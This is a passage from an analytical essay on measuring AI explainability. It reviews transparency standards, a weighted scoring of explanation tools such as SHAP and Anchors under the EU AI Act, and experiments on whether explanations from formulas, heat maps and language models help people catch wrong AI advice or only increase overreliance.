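| Knowledge limits | Operate only in conditions it was designed for, and only when confident enough |

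A false explanation can satisfy the first two principles, as the courteous letters from a model that imitates loan officers easily do. Only the third principle requires an explanation to be true. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can correctly explain a wrong decision. They also accept that an explanation's accuracy and meaning can conflict, because a short explanation that everyone understands may leave out details an expert would need.

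Even the lender's formula does not meet the fourth principle on its own. It would score someone with fifty times the income of any previous borrower without indicating that it had never been tried on such a person. The lender would have to add a check for unusual applicants. Phillips and colleagues meant the principles as a guide to future measurement, and wrote that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

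The engineering association IEEE does have a scale. Its standard 7001-2021, which IEEE (2021) lists as active, promises "measurable, testable levels of transparency". Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which has levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For a robot's users, the levels are roughly these:

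| Level | What the robot's users get |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" |
| 5 | Not defined |

An assessor checks whether the required feature is present, which is easier to agree on than a mark out of five for clarity. The result is a profile with a level for each group of people, instead of a single grade. Winfield and colleagues assess an imaginary robot teddy bear. It reaches level 2 for parents and children because it has an interactive guide, but only level 1 for the general public because it only tells them that it is a robot.

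An assessor who checks for features learns little about whether a system's explanations are faithful. A language model can answer any "why" or "what if" question, so it would seem to qualify for levels 3 and 4. The draft's definition of transparency requires the information to be honest, but an assessor can't establish that by confirming that the model answers. Ana also doesn't fit well into any of the five groups. She isn't a user of the lender's system, and the first levels for the general public are about recognising a machine and knowing what data it collects.

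The most recent standard is the technical specification TS 6254, published in September 2025 by ISO/IEC (2025), a joint effort of two international standards bodies. It does include people like Ana, whom it calls "AI subjects", among those with an interest in explanations. It defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour, so the same system can be explainable to an auditor but not to an applicant. Its table of contents lists properties for describing explanations, such as completeness, depth and the audience's expertise, but no scale for scoring them.

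### Scoring ten tools against the AI Act

In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation tools on such properties and calculated how well each one suits the explanation duties in the EU's AI Act. They started with more than 100 tools from 30 surveys and kept those that at least ten of the surveys cited. All ten explain a model from outside, so a lender can use the scores to choose a tool for its network, but not to decide between the network and the formula.

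They gave each tool a score from 1 ("not exhibited") to 5 ("fully exhibited") on seven properties. A legal expert among them then interpreted what the Act demands. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. Five of the properties count for Article 86, the affected person's right to an explanation. These are the weights, with the scores of SHAP and of the rule-finding tool Anchors:

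| Category | Property | Weight | SHAP | Anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | Names only features that influenced the output | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Faithfulness | Leaves out only irrelevant features | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness | Is hard to manipulate | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Complexity | Uses few features | 1 | 3 | 5 |

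Each score is divided by 5, and the result for a category is a weighted average:

category result = sum of (weight × score ÷ 5) ÷ sum of weights

For robustness, Anchors gets (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 1.5 = 0.33, and SHAP gets (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 1.5 = 0.80. The overall result is the plain average of the three categories, in which a high mark for complexity means a *simple* explanation. These are the top five:

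| Tool | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules chosen with SHAP's help) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM (facts that must be present or absent) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (several counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

SHAP ranks first by a clear margin. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the ranking stayed the same. They present the results as a guide to choosing tools, not as proof that a tool complies with the law.

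Their test kept the three categories equally weighted. Complexity has only one property under Article 86, so the score for using few features makes up a third of the total, twice as much as either faithfulness score. If complexity counted for half and the other categories for a quarter each, Anchors would lead SHAP by 0.76 to 0.75. Someone who thinks affected people need short explanations above all could defend those weights.

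### Two disputed scores

The test also did not vary the 1-to-5 scores, and SHAP's lead depends on its two 5s for faithfulness. Létoffé and colleagues' two-input model is a counterexample to both scores, because SHAP gave credit to the wrong input, which in Sovrano and colleagues' terms is both a false negative and a false positive. The 5s apply only to exact SHAP values, and the paper acknowledges that approximations can be less faithful, but the values in this counterexample were exact. Hooshyar and colleagues also cite earlier work that found major inconsistencies between knowledge extracted from trained networks and the explanations given by SHAP and LIME.

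Suppose a sceptical rater gave SHAP 3 instead of 5 for both properties. Sovrano and colleagues did not try this, so the following is a new calculation that uses their formula and their other scores:

| Tool | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.678 |
| SHAP, with 3s for faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.667 |

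Anchors now leads, and SHAP ties with three other tools. With 4s, SHAP would have stayed first at 0.73, so the sceptic has to take two points off each property to displace it. SHAP's 4 for being hard to manipulate is also open to dispute, because LIME got a 1 and Slack and colleagues fooled both tools in most of their tests. If SHAP also got a 1, 4s for faithfulness would no longer keep it ahead of Anchors.

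Sovrano and colleagues have a possible defence, because they assigned scores by comparing the tools and say that the scores have meaning only within that set. SHAP's 5s might then mean only that it is the most faithful of the ten, which a few counterexamples don't refute. But then a lender can't tell from a faithfulness result of 1.00 whether SHAP is faithful enough for Ana's letter. It also becomes hard to accept the paper's suggestion that the final score can be read as a percentage of alignment with the regulation.

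The comparisons also make the scores depend on one another. Sovrano and colleagues placed RuleSHAP slightly below SHAP for faithfulness, so a rater who lowered SHAP's scores would probably have to lower RuleSHAP's too.

### Averaging scores that only give an order

A 1-to-5 scale of this kind is ordinal. A rating of 4 is better than 3, and 3 is better than 2, but averaging the ratings also assumes that the two steps are equally large, which nobody has established.

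With the published scores, SHAP stays first however the five scores are spaced, as long as they keep their order, but with the sceptic's scores the winner depends on the spacing. Dividing by 5 gives a tool 0.2 for a property it doesn't exhibit. If "not exhibited" counted as 0 and the other scores kept their values, Anchors would fall to 0.63 because it scores 1 for stability, and SHAP and RuleSHAP would share first place at 0.667.

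Averaging also lets a strength in one property make up for a failure in another. Anchors searches partly at random, so Ana might get one short rule on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. Stability is mandatory under Sovrano and colleagues' reading of Article 86, yet Anchors comes second overall because its rules are so short. A lender that took "mandatory" literally would set a minimum score for each mandatory property. With a minimum of 3, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would qualify, and SHAP would qualify whether it was given the 5s or the sceptic's 3s. Setting minimums seems a better use of rough scores than averaging them to two decimal places, although someone would have to justify the minimum chosen.

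### A chatbot's drafts and raters who agree

Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a first draft of the scores, then reviewed it against the research literature and changed every score. The final scores are therefore their own judgements, but the draft may have influenced them. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even when they know it is unreliable. If the chatbot proposed a 4 and the right score was 2, a reviewer might lower it only to 3. To find out whether this happened, someone would have to score the tools without seeing the draft.

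The raters settled disagreements by going back to the literature together. That is a sensible way to reach a final score, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed beforehand. Ten tools and seven properties make 70 scores. Suppose two people score everything separately and agree on 42 of them, or 60%. If both had picked scores at random, they would still have agreed on about 20%. A common measure of agreement allows for this:

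(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.50

The experts have achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Versions of this measure for ordinal scales treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Reporting such a figure for each property would show readers whether experts agree about, for example, simplicity but not faithfulness. High agreement would not prove the scores right, since two people who have read the same favourable surveys of SHAP may both give it a 5.

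### What a rating has to state

A rating of "4 out of 5 for explainability" is of little use on its own, because it depends on who needs the explanation and why. Beaudouin and colleagues illustrate this with a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, while crash investigators need a detailed record of how the car made its decisions. Each group would find the other's explanation nearly useless. Experts should therefore state which audience and decision a rating concerns, and whether it covers the result, the process or both.

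A rating should also give evidence of faithfulness. For Ana's refusal, the lender could rate its formula highly on both result and process for any applicant who has her own file, with the formula itself as evidence. A rating of SHAP for the same applicants could cover only the result, and it would need evidence from the lender's own network. The lender might take 1,000 real refusals and, in each, replace the fact that SHAP ranked highest with the average applicant's value. It could then report how often the refusal became an approval, compared with replacing another fact chosen at random. That would test only one aspect of faithfulness, but a sceptic could repeat it, unlike a score of 5 based on a reading of the literature.

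Finally, anyone reporting a rating should state who made it, whether the raters scored independently and what they stood to gain. The lender's data scientists know the network best, but they may have spent a year building it, which would give them a reason to rate it generously. Outside experts have less reason to be generous, though they may find a SHAP chart easy to read because they have seen hundreds of them. Neither group can tell by introspection how an applicant like Ana, who has never seen such a chart, would interpret it.

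## Testing whether people can use an explanation

The lender could find out how applicants interpret a SHAP chart by showing it to some of them and giving them a task that uses it. Even a faithful explanation that experts rate highly may not help the person reading it. Experiments have measured several kinds of usefulness, and an explanation that does well on one often doesn't do well on another.

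The lender could recruit people for such an experiment and test four things. To test whether they can predict the model, it could ask them what its network would do with a debt of 10 instead of 12, a task that Mayne and colleagues gave to other language models. To test whether they can spot errors, it could mix in some mistaken refusals and count how many people notice. If loan officers make the final decisions with the network's advice, it could test whether they decide better with explanations than without. To test whether refused applicants accept the decision, it could ask them whether they trust it or would appeal.

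### A visible formula and too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examined whether people do better on these tasks when they can see a short formula. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the lender's formula, and used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw its weights and others saw only the price it suggested. Both versions almost always suggested the same price, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

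In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would suggest, saw its suggestion, and then gave their own estimate. This produced two measures:

prediction error = |model's price − person's guess of the model's price|

deviation = |model's price − person's own estimate|

A small deviation from the model's price is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong. People who saw the two-feature formula had the smallest prediction error. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version with its weights hidden. Both groups would have done better on average by copying the model's price.

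The last two apartments in the experiment were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure on their screens corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

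Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The visible formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they saw no warning, but it made no significant difference if they did.

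The visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing that it would overvalue bathrooms. This would have been much harder with an opaque model. A formula is evidently more useful to someone searching for a model's faults than to someone paid $2.50 to price a dozen apartments.

### Clinicians who could see the model's mistake

Professionals might catch errors that laypeople miss. Jabbour and colleagues tested this between April 2022 and January 2023 with clinicians in 13 American states, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The clinicians read nine short descriptions of acutely ill hospital patients and diagnosed them, sometimes with predictions from an AI model. Some of these predictions were systematically biased, and some clinicians also received explanations that highlighted the parts of an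 image the model had relied on.

pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary model and explanations than without AI. With a biased model they were 11.3 points less accurate, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

The bias was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Perhaps the clinicians misunderstood the highlighting. A doctor might take a highlighted bone for a sign of disease, when it actually showed that the model was relying on an irrelevant part of the image. A plain sentence saying so might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

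Other studies of doctors give mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews several studies, and in one of the more rigorous ones, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations, and explanations made them better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones.

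### Explanations written by language models

A language model's written explanation is easier to read than a heat map, which might help people notice its errors or make them more likely to believe them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The explanations gave reasons for the answer and were not presented as descriptions of how the model had reached it.

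Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test with 125 high school graduates. They used science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which they expected to be too hard for the participants to check. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones and earned 25 cents per correct judgement. These are the shares of answers that people accepted in the two experiments:

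| Experiment | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
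| | Answer and the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, which is called overreliance. Providing sources reduced overreliance, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one.

Contradictions in an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, and still accepted 69.7% when it contradicted itself.

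Average accuracy can hide overreliance. In this experiment, adding an explanation gained people 11.0 points on right answers and cost them 4.6 on wrong ones. If those effects stayed the same for a model that is right a share *p* of the time, the overall change would be:

11.0 × *p* − 4.6 × (1 − *p*)

This is positive whenever *p* is above about 0.3. If a model is right 95% of the time, explanations would raise people's overall accuracy by about 10 points but make them worse at catching the model's errors.

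In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a model's reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people regardless of whether the answer is right. People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement over showing only the answer was about seven answers and could easily be chance.

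People were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. When they found the model's reasoning helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of its answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly, little better than guessing. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, even though a different model had written it afterwards.

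Radiologists seem to have benefited more from step-by-step reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with its reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

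The evidence is weak for Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. When both the diagnosis and the text with it were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% without. GPT-4 was also right more often when it had to reason (80% of cases instead of 75%), so some radiologists had better advice. The benefit of reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, although that also removed cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

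Giving radiologists a list of five possible diagnoses worked badly, although one might expect the alternatives to make them more critical. When GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, they still chose it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether its explanation was correct.

Explanations can also make people reconsider their own judgement. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 laypeople classified excerpts from radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. People were more likely to correct a mistaken first impression when the AI's recommendation came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was also wrong. These results are hard to combine into one conclusion, and in November 2026 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still described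 the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting.

### More trust and fewer appeals

Many studies measure trust instead of performance. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 of them and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Trust is a poor guide to performance. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, the format of a medical AI's explanations affected how much people trusted it but not how accurately they diagnosed. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people's greater trust and sense of understanding partly accounted for their overreliance on the AI.

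Trust can determine whether affected people challenge a decision. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. In the study, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

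The researchers attribute the increase in trust mainly to a feeling of respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. People have good reason to value being respected, but feeling respected doesn't show that the ruling was right. The participants only imagined the case, so they couldn't check the explanation against what had happened. A general description of how the AI worked, which need not mention the person's case, discouraged appeals almost as much as an account of the recommendation did.

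Here is an invented example of why the number of appeals is a bad measure of an explanation. A court rules against 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. Without explanations, 60% appeal, whether or not the court was right. The court then tries two kinds of explanation:

| | Appeals among the 900 rightly decided | Appeals among the 100 wrongly decided | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 540 | 60 | 600 |
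| Reassuring explanation | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Informative explanation | 360 | 90 | 450 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a quarter. But 55 people accept a wrong ruling when given the reassuring explanation, compared with 40 when given none and 10 when given the informative one.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* gives two reasons to value people's ability to contest a ruling: it corrects errors and respects their dignity. A reassuring explanation can make people feel respected while discouraging them from contesting a decision, as the letter from Sam's bank might have done.

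### What a sound test needs

A test must include some wrong AI advice to show whether an explanation helps people judge the advice or only persuades them to follow it. If all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often also makes them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it used only cases in which the advice was correct.

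A test also needs a group that gets the same outputs without explanations. Otherwise the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% would look like a benefit of the heat map, when most of it came with the prediction alone. The participants should be the kind of people who will use the explanation, and they need something to lose, because someone on a flat fee can save time by agreeing with everything. The experiments meet these conditions to different degrees:

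| Experiment | Stakes | Wrong outputs | Comparison without explanations | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Flat fee | Two odd apartments | Yes, with hidden weights | American laypeople |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Written cases | From a biased model | Yes | Clinicians |
| Kim and colleagues | Flat fee | Half | Yes | American adults |
| Palod and colleagues | Bonus of up to $2 | Half | Yes | High school graduates |
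| Spitzer and colleagues | Written cases | 20% to 35% | Yes, but the AI's answers differed | Radiologists |
| Dublin court study | Imagined ruling | No separate results | Yes | UK adults |

None of these experiments involved people checking real decisions about themselves. The lender could come closer by inviting past applicants to review practice refusals based on their own details. It would plant a false entry in half of the files and pay people for correctly deciding whether to challenge each refusal. Some would receive only the refusal, some would also see their file, and some would see both the file and an explanation. If the explanation helped, people who received it would challenge more of the mistaken refusals than people who saw only the refusal and file, without challenging more of the correct ones.

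### Which arguments for explanation the findings affect

Baum and colleagues argued that Herbert, the personnel manager, needs the system's actual reasons before he can take responsibility for following its advice. Jabbour's findings show that having those reasons may not be enough. The clinicians' accuracy suffered even though they could see that the model was using irrelevant features. A company that gives Herbert a SHAP chart therefore can't assume that it enables him to catch the system's mistakes.

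The findings are also a problem for Justifiable AI, in which a second model generates arguments for the first one's recommendation. In both experiments with language-model answers, people accepted somewhat more wrong answers when the answers came with a supporting argument. These participants were not experts, and defenders of the proposal expect experts to find the flaws in bad arguments. But the radiologists in Spitzer's study followed wrong diagnoses just as often when they could read the reasoning. Providing sources or arguments on both sides seems safer than arguing for only one side, though the evidence for two-sided arguments is thin.

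The Dublin study supports the view that people experience an explanation as a sign of respect. It also fits the conclusion of Wasserman Rozen and colleagues that explanations to ordinary users mainly strengthen the decision-maker's authority. A court could want to explain its rulings to show respect or to strengthen its authority, and the fall in appeals would be the same.

Vredenburgh's argument that people need explanations to plan and to correct mistakes is still largely untested. The clinicians had to work out whether bone density was relevant to a stranger's illness, and the high school graduates had to judge physics they couldn't do. Ana would only have to remember whether she had missed a payment, so she may be much better at spotting an error than they were, if the explanation mentions the payment.
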